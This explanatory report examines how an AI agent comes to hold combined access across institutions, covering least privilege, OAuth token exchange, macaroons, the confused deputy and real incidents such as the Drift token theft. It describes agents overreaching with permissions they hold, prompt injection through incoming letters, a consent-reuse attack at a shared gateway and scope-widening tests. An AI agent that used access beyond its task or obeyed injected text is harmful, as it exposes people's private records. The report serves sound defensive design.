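# How to stop an AI agent from accumulating access across institutions

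## How one agent comes to hold access that no person holds

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software, for example to look up records, fill in forms or send messages. Each institution whose records it uses decides separately whether to give it access, so an agent that coordinates work between several institutions can end up with a combination of access that no employee of any of them has. Permission accumulation happens when a principal's total access grows through separate grants without anyone approving the total. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority somebody can state, limit and audit, and in this case it is the agent.

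This report uses one invented example throughout. A city wants to reach tenants before their landlords file for eviction, so it sets up an agent for its housing caseworkers and asks four institutions to give it access. The housing authority lets the agent read rent arrears, the benefits agency household income, a clinic appointments, and the school district attendance and home addresses. At each institution, an official reviews the request, finds it reasonable and approves it. The housing authority's staff still see only arrears, and the clinic's receptionists never see rent records, but the agent can read all four sources. When a caseworker asks which families to call first, the agent uses all four to produce the list.

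Each of the four sets of records is a silo, meaning that one institution alone controls it and sets its access rules. All four officials applied their own rules correctly.

### Agents, tokens, scopes and grants

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a language model and surrounding software that together run a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model only produces output. The software turns that output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. A tool is any action or service the software makes available to the model, such as a database query or an email account.

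In the example, the model writes a request for a list of tenants more than a month behind on rent, the software sends it to the housing authority's server, and the answer goes into the agent's working memory, where the model can use it to plan the next step. The answer stays there for the rest of the session, which runs from the start of a task until the software discards that memory. The four sets of records can therefore be combined within one session without anyone building a merged database that an auditor could find.

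The city's agent is an orchestrating agent, which splits a task into parts, calls tools or other agents to do them, and combines the results. An agent that receives part of a task is a sub-agent. One might check the clinic's calendar while another drafts letters. Much of this communication now uses two protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's A2A gives them a standard way to communicate with each other. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues that these protocols have solved the problem of connecting agents faster than the problem of authorising them. When one agent passes a subtask to a second, the second either reuses the first one's credentials, with all the access they give, or works with none of its own and leaves no record of who authorised it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that each agent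 pass on only the access that the subtask requires, a practice known as attenuation.

A program usually gets access through a token, a string of characters it sends with each request in place of a password. Under OAuth, the common standard, someone with authority over an account clicks "Allow" and the program receives a token with limits attached. Those limits, called its scope, specify which records the program can use, which actions it can take and for how long. The grant is the institution's decision to let a principal use a named resource, and the token represents that decision. The clinic's token might permit reading appointment dates, exclude doctors' notes and expire on 30 June. The clinic's server checks the token at every request and refuses anything outside its scope. A place outside the model where such a check happens is called an enforcement point. Many tokens work for anyone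 who presents them.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, holds that an agent's workflow needs a separate authorisation decision at every trust boundary, because a valid permission at one does not establish permission at the next. For instance, an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it on. This is sound, but it does not solve the city's problem. The clinic's server can establish that the agent may read appointments, but it cannot detect what happens once those appointments are combined with the school district's addresses. All four enforcement points in the example work, but each covers only one silo.

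In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. They had not yet seen organisations connect different agents across several business functions. If the city's agent used many sub-agents, it would be ahead of ordinary practice, but a single agent with four tokens is enough for access to accumulate.

### Why reviewing each grant misses the total

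With n silos there are n grants to review. The number of combinations of two or more silos is 2^n − n − 1, because the 2^n possible selections include the empty one and n that contain a single silo. Four silos give 11 combinations (six pairs, four triples and the full set), and ten silos give 1,013.

The last institution to join adds the most combinations. The first three institutions had created four. When the school district joined, the total rose to 11, so one official created seven new combinations after reading a single form about attendance and addresses that mentioned none of them.

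Most of the combinations the formula counts are probably harmless. A reviewer with a complete list of the agent's grants would look at the whole list and ask whether any part of it was troubling, rather than work through 1,013 cases. But none of the four institutions has that list. The clinic's managers know that they admitted a city agent, but they may never hear that the school district did the same eight months later. Even if the city circulated a list, the next grant would make it out of date.

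Microsoft describes the same problem inside a single company in its guidance on agents' identities and permissions. If an agent can reach a firm's email, files, support tickets and source code, each connection may seem to carry little risk when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent link data from all four and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft advises using tools that analyse permissions in aggregate. A company can do this because one administrator can in principle see every role the agent holds. The city's agent has no such administrator. City staff can list the tokens they hold, but they do not set the clinic's rules or know what would alarm its privacy officer.

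The count of combinations is too low in one respect, because an agent's reach depends on the other agents it can influence as well as on its own permissions (Parisel, 2026, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*). An agent with no access to sensitive data may also be able to approve someone else's access. Suppose the clinic runs its own scheduling agent and the city's agent can send it messages. Anything the scheduling agent might be induced to return then counts toward the city agent's total access, even though the city was never granted access to it. Parisel also treats any channel between two agents as two-way, since the results that come back can carry instructions. The model is deliberately cautious and meant for use at the design stage. It includes every path that agents could use, and Parisel does not claim that they use all of them.

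### Three routes to accumulation

Some agents accumulate access because nobody withdraws old grants. For example, the school district opens its attendance records to an agent for a winter pilot. The pilot ends in March, but the agent's token still works in October. According to Microsoft's guidance, temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. The same guidance describes how access can also grow more slowly. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick, later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and widens the role instead of redesigning it. In a 2026 survey that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates ran for the security company Cequence, 31% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and many of those had real credentials that nobody cleaned up.

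An agent can also gain broad access through a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the city runs its agent under one account for thirty caseworkers, that account must cover every record that any of them might need, and each caseworker can then reach all of those records through the agent unless another control prevents it. O'Reilly notes that when several agents share an account, their actions all look alike in the logs. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) rejects broad service accounts for agents and requires that agents have their own identities, with explicit and bounded permissions.

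The practice is nonetheless widespread. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The survey found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than they need. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

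That last figure seems to conflict with the survey for Cequence, in which 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed. The wording may explain some of the gap, and people may judge their own agents more kindly than agents in general. But two groups of professionals gave nearly opposite answers within a year, which suggests that opinions about excess access are weak evidence. Answers about what organisations do are better evidence, and only 33% in the Cequence survey said they provision agents with least privilege, the rule that a principal should hold only the access its task needs. Both surveys' sponsors sell remedies for excess access.

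An agent can also accumulate access through separate grants from separate institutions, which are the main subject here. Stale grants and shared accounts are faults that an organisation can fix by itself once it finds them, by revoking the token or giving the agent its own identity. Suppose the city has done this, and its agent has a dedicated identity, tokens that expire after ninety days, and scopes that cover only the fields the task requires. The agent still reads four silos. None of the grants is a mistake that somebody could correct, and each institution has authority over only its own grant.

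### Misuse, overreach and the legitimate user

An outsider who steals an agent's accumulated access can do harm with it, and so can the agent itself or a person with full permission to use the agent. A defence against one of these may do nothing to stop the others.

An outsider can steal the access an agent has collected, as happened with Drift in August 2025. Drift is Salesloft's chat agent for sales and leads. Businesses connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records, and Drift's systems kept the resulting access tokens. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations, according to the investigation summarised on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

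*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's first-hand account, reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the exports for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to further systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token for the application. Larsen told CyberScoop, in *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though Salesforce spoke only of a small number of customers. Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had made it possible to reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

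Each of those organisations had approved a connection between Drift and its own records, but none had been in a position to approve a program that held working keys to hundreds of companies at once. The limits on individual grants reduced what each victim could lose, though they had no effect on the number of victims. The intruder also reached Drift's email integration, but Larsen and colleagues report that this exposed only the accounts customers had specifically connected, not the rest of each customer's email domain.

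Unlike the city's agent, Drift served its customers one by one and had no task that required combining their records, so it accumulated hundreds of grants of much the same kind. But like the city's agent, it was the single holder of many grants. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm, describes attackers turning to vendors because one breach there yields ready-made access to many customers. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reported another such breach, at the business intelligence platform Klue, which at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed in June 2026 had affected them. As with Drift, the attackers used OAuth tokens.

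An agent can overreach without anyone stealing its access, by using permissions it properly holds for a step that nobody intended. In an example from O'Reilly, an agent with permission to read a company's quarterly revenue passes the figures to a charting agent, which sends them to a service outside the company to draw the chart. In the city's case, the agent might write to a landlord asking for patience and mention, as a reason, that the tenant has weekly appointments at the clinic. It had permission to read the appointments and to send letters. An agent with access only to arrears could not have disclosed the appointments. Overreach of some kind seems to be common. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey paid for by the agent-security company Zenity, found that only 8% of respondents said agents never exceed their intended permissions. That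 figure covers excesses of any severity, and Zenity has a commercial interest in the result.

The legitimate user is the hardest of the three to guard against, because no token has leaked and the agent has done as instructed. A caseworker with a valid login might ask the agent about a former partner, or a manager might ask for every family with low income, poor school attendance and frequent clinic visits. The user then knows things that none of the four institutions would have told them directly. They may also learn things that no single set of records shows, which is called aggregation inference. Users can accumulate power as well as knowledge. If the benefits agency later widens its grant so that the agent can flag a household for review, the caseworker gains power over that household's payments, and the official who signed the grant may not know that the caseworker exists.

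## Least privilege, and why narrowing each grant does not limit the total

The usual remedy for excess access is to limit each grant to what the task requires. All four officials in the eviction example could and should do this. Narrowing each grant firmly limits authority that passes down a chain, from a user to an agent and from that agent to a sub-agent. But when separate institutions each give authority to the same agent, every new grant adds to the total, however careful the officials are.

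### Two principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for software that guards stored information. Under least privilege, every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a set of course notes on the paper, describes complete mediation as the core of access control today. The two principles depend on each other, since a narrow permission protects little if a program can reach a record by a route the system doesn't check.

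The city's agent can comply with both principles at every institution and still read all four silos, partly because least privilege limits access to what a job requires but gives no grounds for objecting to the job itself. If the city defines the job as ranking families by arrears, income, appointments and attendance, even the smallest set of privileges that suffices includes all four sources.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define what an agent needs as the collection of all permission sets that would let it finish by at least one plan. Suppose an agent could identify the families at risk equally well by using data on arrears and income or data on arrears and attendance. Neither set contains the other, so "least" does not determine which one the agent should get. *Rethinking Access Control for AI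 Agents* adds that agents often choose a plan only after looking at intermediate results, when the grant has already been written. An official who wants the agent to succeed therefore has a reason to allow for several plans, which means granting more access than any one of them uses.

### Intersection along a chain, union across institutions

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "domain" for the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly. Authority is also a set. Each member is a permitted access, which pairs a record with an action, such as reading one tenant's arrears balance. Two basic set operations explain why narrowing succeeds in one arrangement and fails in the other.

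Take a chain inside the housing authority. A supervisor can read the balances of 8,000 tenants and edit their payment plans. She lets the agent read balances for the 3,000 tenants in the northern district. The agent gives a sub-agent access to the 400 of them who are more than a month behind, so that it can draft letters. Through a slip, the sub-agent's token also lists permission to edit payment plans. The sub-agent still cannot edit anything, because the agent never received that permission and could not pass it on. If U is the supervisor's authority, G₁ the agent's grant and G₂ the sub-agent's, then the authority at the end of the chain is their intersection, meaning only what all three allow:

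A = U ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets in it, so adding a link to the chain either shrinks the authority or leaves it unchanged. An overly broad grant at one link does no harm if an earlier grant was narrow enough.

Now take the four institutions. The agent may do whatever any of them allows, so its authority is the union of the grants:

A = G(housing) ∪ G(benefits) ∪ G(clinic) ∪ G(school)

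An agent's total authority is the union of its grants, so it is never smaller than any single grant. Adding a grant can only enlarge that authority or leave it unchanged, so a careful grant cannot offset a careless one.

Suppose each of the four institutions opens one record for each of the same 8,000 families, which gives the agent 32,000 records. The officials then apply least privilege and cut every grant to the 400 families who are behind on rent. This reduces the total by 95%, to 1,600 records, and a thief who stole the tokens would get far less. But the agent can still see the rent, income, clinic visits and schooling of each of those 400 families, so it can put together as much about each of them as before.

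The four silos hold different records about overlapping groups of people, so the agent can build a full profile of everyone covered by all four grants. Each institution can reduce the number of full profiles by covering fewer people in its own grant. If the clinic gives the agent the records of only 50 of the 400 families, the agent can build at most 50 full profiles. It still has rent, income and schooling records for the other 350, and the clinic cannot change that. To judge whether to withhold its own records, an institution needs to know what the others have granted.

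In practice, an agent's total access is the combination of what it receives from every institution. Each institution's authority may pass through several links before the agent uses it, and the agent receives only the permissions that every link allows. Attenuation, which narrows the permissions passed along at a link, can reduce what the agent receives from each institution, but it doesn't limit how many institutions grant the agent access.

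### How tokens narrow authority today

Besides attenuation, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that some agents may need a separate permission to grant access, because an agent that can do a task may not be a good judge of who else should do it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) specifies an extension of OAuth that engineers can use to build attenuation. A program sends its token to an authorisation server, which issues a different one for the next service. In the standard's example, the new token works at a single backend service for one minute. The token can also record who acts for whom. Under what the standard calls impersonation, the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the token names both the user and, in a field called "act", the agent. If the clinic's log shows only a caseworker's name, an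 auditor cannot tell whether the caseworker or the agent opened the file, but a delegated token identifies the agent as well.

The standard permits a narrower token but does not require one. It also creates no lasting tie between the old token and the new, so cancelling one does not automatically cancel the other. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard sets no common rules for preserving and validating the record of who delegated to whom across successive exchanges, and proposes six ways of doing so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar gap for agents that act for users across organisational boundaries. Both documents are drafts. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a token's contents stay fixed once it is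 issued, whereas agents can come up with actions that nobody thought to list.

Macaroons, a kind of token dating from 2014, let the holder narrow access by adding restrictions, called caveats, before passing the token on. The city's agent could take a clinic token, add "March only" and "these 400 patients only", and give the result to a sub-agent, which could add further caveats but could not remove those two. Several newer designs for agents build on this idea. CAPMAS selects a scope by matching its meaning to the task, then fixes it in a macaroon. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that selecting the scope may depend on a model, while the cryptography only prevents later holders from widening it. If the model selects too broad a scope, the cryptography will not correct it. Another design uses Biscuit tokens, to which holders can only append. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent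 AI Systems* reports that this design verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attack attempts in the paper's own tests, so neither speed nor cryptography seems to prevent holders from narrowing access this way.

Each of these techniques narrows authority at one institution at a time. A caveat on the clinic's token does not restrict the school district's token. Token exchange does provide one way to limit a total. A program can request a token that works at several services, and Jones and colleagues explain that this amounts to requesting every listed scope at every listed service, so two scopes at four services make eight rights. Because one server receives the whole request, it can refuse if the request covers too many services. But the city's agent asks four servers for one token each, so each server receives only a modest request.

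### When nobody checks that a link is narrower

Even along a chain, authority shrinks only if software compares each link with the one before it. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a design without this comparison. They built a synthetic healthcare reimbursement workflow with four participants: a client program that starts the claim, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. The insurer's agent receives its request from the hospital's agent, but the authority behind the claim comes from the patient's side. It therefore has to verify both who sent the request and what the patient's agent originally authorised. The prototype verified the sender with a signature on each request, and the authorisation with a protected record that travelled with the claim.

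The researchers then tried 15 adversarial conditions, including false senders, altered amounts, reused requests and expired authorisations. The prototype rejected 14 and accepted one, in a test of only the check on the delegation path. In that test, the researchers added the power to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent, and the check let it through. The check confirmed that the right participants appeared in the right order but did not compare one scope with the next, so the design could establish who had delegated to whom, but not that each had delegated less than it held. Donno and colleagues warn against reading this as a way for an outsider to get into the complete system, because an outsider would lack the key that protects the record.

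In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues considered a participant that the others trust. All the components that create or check the authorisation record shared one key. A hospital agent with that key raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, and every later check accepted the new figure. A valid record proved only that some holder of the key had written it. The full set of checks took about five milliseconds of local processing, so processing time does not explain the omission. The experiment used invented data, a fixed order of participants and one computer, so it cannot show how often real systems lack the comparison. Donno and colleagues suggest two remedies, macaroons and a design called Lineage, in which the server that holds the records controls the chain and prevents scopes from widening.

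Software can also lose a restriction by accident. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Krti Tallam reports a case from a company's production AI platform, where a gateway was supposed to confine each user to a shared workspace. When the gateway failed to bind a user's login session to the workspace, it silently fell back to a global login. It still knew who the user was but no longer applied the workspace limit, and later requests reached resources outside the workspace. In the notation above, the user should have had U ∩ W, where W is what the workspace allows, but the gateway used U alone. The engineers fixed this by making the gateway refuse the request whenever the binding fails.

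On the same platform, the function for entering a workspace reported success even when the binding had not happened, so users believed they were working inside a boundary that did not exist. Neither fault involved an attacker. Tallam attributes both to ordinary decisions by competent engineers, and says that cases from one system do not prove the general model. They are still useful evidence about how restrictions fail, because keeping a service running after an error is normally good engineering, but here it widened access.

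### What a proof of non-amplification leaves open

Zhang and Zhang have proved what would follow if engineers closed all these gaps and every chain narrowed as it should. They study agents that change after they are authorised, by storing new memories, acquiring tools or moving to a new phase of a task. In their model, each grant fixes a ceiling, B, at the start. The authority in force at a given moment, P, can shrink freely and can grow when the agent produces suitable evidence, but the system always keeps it within B. Only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling.

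The theorem concerns protected effects, which are actions with consequences outside the agent, such as sending a message or reading a guarded file. It has four premises:

- An external monitor handles every protected effect.
- The monitor's description of a request covers everything the request will actually do.
- All authority in force, including delegated authority, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
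- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

If these premises hold, every protected effect lies within at least one user-issued ceiling, because the effect lies within the request, the request within the authority in force, and that authority within the ceiling. The premises are demanding, and Zhang and Zhang show that if the monitor's view of the agent falls out of date, for example because it missed a new tool, the number of effects outside the ceiling can grow without limit.

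In the more detailed version of the theorem, the union of all the ceilings bounds everything the agent does. Applied to the city, the theorem would guarantee that the agent never acts outside what the four institutions granted, but it would allow everything inside those four grants. If a fifth institution joined, the theorem would still hold, with a larger bound.

The result also covers each effect separately and does not cover the information that passes between them. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that an agent can read a secret under one grant and send a message under another, with both actions in scope, and that the message may reveal the secret. The letter to the landlord that mentions a tenant's clinic appointments is an example. Zhang and Zhang's detailed model requires the monitor to justify each action under exactly one grant, so two narrow grants cannot together license an action that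 neither allows. This is useful, but the city's agent needs no such action. It reads each silo under that silo's own grant and combines the answers in its working memory, where no protected effect occurs for the monitor to check.

One part of Zhang and Zhang's model might help limit the agent's total access, although they do not use it that way. Each grant lists the kinds of change it can survive, and any other change suspends it. They count a new credential among the changes that can make an old grant stale. The clinic could therefore write a grant that lapses as soon as the agent receives a credential from another institution, so that its managers could review the grant before the agent combined anything. But the monitor would have to learn of the new credential, and the clinic's server cannot see what the school district issues. The paper formalises the model without reporting measurements,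 so it also does not show how often such rules would interrupt useful work.

### Limiting the agent to its user's own access

A natural reply is that the agent should never hold more authority than the person using it. Let U be that person's authority and A the union of everything the institutions have granted the agent. Under this rule, the agent can use only A ∩ U, so the size of A would no longer matter because the user's own limits would restrict it.

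Least privilege works well inside one institution. Ibrahim and Li propose that an employee's assistant inherit the employee's existing rights to documents, which saves the company from writing a second set of rules for agents. This also deals with the shared service account that covers thirty caseworkers, because an agent working for one caseworker can open only what that caseworker could open alone. But *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* points out that an agent which inherits all of a user's authority violates least privilege, while an agent with only its own service identity may be unable to finish the job. A finance director who asks an agent to book a room should not have to give it access to the payroll. An agent should have only the access that its user holds, its own grant allows and the task requires.

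The rule causes a problem across institutions because the city's caseworkers have accounts only at the housing authority. The agent's grants from the benefits agency, the clinic and the school district don't overlap with a caseworker's authority, so the agent can't use them. It can then rank families only by arrears, which the caseworker could have done with a spreadsheet, and it should label the list as partial so that nobody mistakes it for the full assessment.

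The city could respond by opening accounts for its caseworkers at all four institutions. The agent would then have no more access than its user, as the rule requires. But the rule doesn't limit the user's own access, so thirty people would each have the combination that nobody had before.

It also breaks down when several people work through one agent. If a housing officer, a benefits officer, a nurse and a school counsellor meet about a family and each connects their own account, every token belongs to a real person who is entitled to it, yet the agent holds the combined access of all four. It is then unclear who may read the agent's answer. On a strict view, only someone entitled to see every input may read it, and here nobody is. The city can withhold the answer from all four, or it can let each of them see things that their own account would not show. It could also keep the four users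 in separate sessions with separate memories, but then it would have four single-institution assistants and no combined answer. In meetings like this, caseworkers and their colleagues share information under rules about what they may disclose to each other, and a rule about the agent's access cannot replace those rules.

### Influence that a permission review misses

So far the count has included only permissions that the agent itself holds. Parisel, whose model also counts an agent's influence over other agents, argues that reviewing permissions one by one will miss some of the most serious cases, including influence over whoever makes a decision. Suppose the benefits agency runs an agent that decides requests for wider access based on notes in a shared case file, and the city's agent can write to that file. A reviewer who lists the city agent's permissions will find permission to write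 notes but no power to approve anything. Yet the benefits agency's agent uses those notes to decide whether the city's agent gets more access. In Parisel's model this is a violation, because an agent can influence the decision that controls its own access.

In this model, an agent's effective autonomy is the set of actions permitted to it or to any agent it can reach through a chain of influence. A system satisfies "least autonomy" if every agent's effective autonomy stays within a set budget, a policy explicitly authorises every significant link of influence, and no two agents form one of the model's prohibited combinations, such as the one with the case file. The budget is directly relevant to permission accumulation because it applies even to an agent that never communicates with another.

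To measure an agent against the budget, Parisel arranges an organisation's resources in a tree and takes the distance between two actions to be

2^−(2D+1) × F

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources and F is a factor between 1 and 2 for their sensitivity. If the only thing two resources have in common is the root of the tree, D is 0 and the distance is one half, before the sensitivity factor. In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes audit evidence for the operations division and reads legal holds for the corporate division. The distance is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875, well over the budget of 0.5, so the agent fails although it has no contact with any other agent.

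If each of the city's four institutions were a main branch of such a tree, any two silos would be at least 0.5 apart, and the agent would exceed the same budget as soon as it held sensitive access in two of them. This is an advantage over the token techniques, none of which would have raised an alarm. However, the measure detects broad access without tracking its accumulation. An agent's score is the largest distance between any two of its actions, so an agent with sensitive access to two silos gets the same score as one with equally sensitive access to ten. If the city accepted two silos as a justified exception and raised the budget to allow them, the agent could gain access to the third and fourth without changing its score.

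Parisel is right that a list of an agent's own permissions understates what it can bring about. Effective autonomy is deliberately cautious, so it overstates this, and the theory does not show where the true extent lies between the two. The theory also requires a policy owner who can draw the whole tree, label its branches and set the budget, and the city's case has no such person. The method has been demonstrated only on ten invented agents in an invented firm, so we do not yet know how many harmless arrangements it would flag in a working organisation.

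## The confused deputy and borrowed authority

When the benefits agency's agent widens someone's access because of a note the city's agent wrote, it acts as a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Engineers have known about this fault since the 1970s and have a good remedy, which prevents some of the harm an agent with four grants can do but does not stop the agent from collecting the grants.

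### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered customers a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, and a customer who ran it could name a file for its debugging output.

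Tymshare also wanted statistics on which features of the language people used, so its engineers had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

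No part was clearly at fault. The operating system applied its rule correctly. The code that wrote the debugging output was also correct at first, and became dangerous only when the engineers later added the licence for an unrelated purpose. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse every file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory and might want their output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, so somebody would have to keep a list and update it whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

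Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for debugging output and its own licence for statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between them. If the compiler had used that command to select the customer's authority when opening the billing file, the operating system would have refused. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting. An agent with thirty users and grants from four institutions also has many more than two authorities to choose between.

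### Joining the name to the permission

According to *Confused Deputy*, a forum note on the case, the accident was possible because the file's name did not carry the authority needed to open the file, and the system silently used the program's own permission instead. Such authority is ambient, meaning that a program exercises it simply by naming something, without choosing which permission to use.

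A capability removes the confusion because it is an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and gives whoever holds it the right to use that thing. In Hardy's version, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply another for the file that should receive debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass to the compiler, so the compiler would no longer need to check file names.

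Hardy and colleagues built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle and found that their capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on permission lists. Hardy also warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

That warning applies to agents. An OAuth token resembles a capability, because possessing it gives access. But suppose the city's software keeps all four tokens in one store. When the model requests one family's appointments, it only names the record. The software finds the clinic's token and attaches it, regardless of who wanted the record or why. The city's agent then has ambient authority over all four silos, although each token is narrow.

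### What changes with a language model

Tymshare's engineers could at least read the compiler's code and work out what it would do. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a deputy whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading its code. It has more authority than the current request needs, it can choose to use different parts of that authority even when the input is the same, and it receives instructions and data through a single channel.

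A tenant's letter, an email and the caseworker's question all enter the agent's working memory as text through a single channel. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injection as a way around authorisation. The letter's writer has no authority over the clinic's records, but if the model follows an instruction in the letter, the agent uses the authority it holds on its user's behalf. An inbox therefore needs attention both as something the agent must have permission to read and as a source of text from strangers.

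Because the model's choice is probabilistic, testing can show that failures are rare but not that they are impossible. An agent that opened a wrong record in one request out of a thousand and handled 2,000 requests a month would open about two wrong records a month. Filters that detect injected instructions lower this rate. Baig and colleagues favour using them but argue that security should not depend on the model choosing correctly. A model that holds several capabilities can still pick the wrong one, so it should hold only those the current task requires.

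Authority is also spread over more parties than in Hardy's story. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user, the operator that deploys the agent, the orchestrating agent, its sub-agents and the services they call. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, or may have no right to use a tool the operator offers. A valid token shows that the agent may call the service, but not whether the right person authorised this action for this task.

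### A clerk's question and the clinic's grant

A clerk at the housing authority asks the city's agent for a good time to visit Ms Rivera about her arrears. The agent finds her address in the housing records and then, to be helpful, checks the clinic's calendar. It advises the clerk to avoid Tuesday and Friday mornings, when Ms Rivera is at the clinic.

The clerk now knows that a tenant who is behind on rent visits a clinic twice a week. The clerk did not ask for medical information and may not have wanted it. No one tricked the agent, and the clinic's server correctly accepted a valid token for appointment dates. But the clinic had agreed to help rank families at risk of eviction, and its receptionist would not have given those dates to a clerk who telephoned. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent had authority from two sources, and it used the clinic's grant to answer a question from someone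 with access only to housing records.

Capabilities would prevent this. The city's software would open the clerk's session with a capability for the housing records only, so the agent could not read the calendar even if the model judged it useful. When a caseworker started the ranking task that the clinic had approved, the software would open another session with capabilities for all four sources.

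### Consent at a shared gateway

Authority can also pass from one agent to another when several agents share a gateway. Suppose the city runs one gateway to the clinic's booking system. The clinic's authorisation server identifies the gateway by a single client identity, however many agents connect through it. In January a nurse approves access for a scheduling agent, and the server stores a record of that consent in the nurse's browser. In June another agent requests access through the same gateway in the nurse's name. The server matches the gateway to the earlier consent and skips the approval screen, so the second agent gets access that the nurse never approved. If an attacker controls that agent, the attacker can use the booking system as the nurse.

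According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, this attack requires all four of these conditions. The gateway uses one fixed identity with the outside service, it lets new clients register themselves, the outside service remembers consent, and the gateway does not ask for separate consent for each client. The gateway's operator can remove the last condition without help from the outside service.

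In the Model Context Protocol's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a gateway with a fixed identity to get the user's consent for each client that registers itself before forwarding the request. The best-practice guidance adds that the gateway must keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and that its consent page must name the client, list the scopes and show where the tokens will go. The specification also forbids a server from accepting tokens meant for another service or passing a client's token on to the next service. If a server passes a token on, the next service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong program.

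These rules will stand for some months, since the maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra plan the next version for 30 March 2027 (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026). But the rules protect only people whose software follows them, and Dhamsania warns that older servers may not have kept up (*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, 2026).

Even if a gateway complies fully, the nurse is in the same position as the four officials. The consent page covers one agent's access to one service and does not have to list what the agent can read elsewhere.

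### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026 strangers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that people locked out of their accounts could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug in a separate piece of code, the system did not check the address they gave against the one on file, so it sent links for other people's accounts to addresses that the strangers supplied. The strangers could then log in if the account did not have two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts defaced over one weekend included those of the Obama White House and the Space Force's chief master sergeant.

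Whittaker reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), citing a filing in Maine, that Meta notified at least 20,225 people and dated the first takeovers to around 17 April. The number of hijacked accounts may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users there an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' owners. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and that day disabled the assistant and cancelled every reset link issued through the faulty code.

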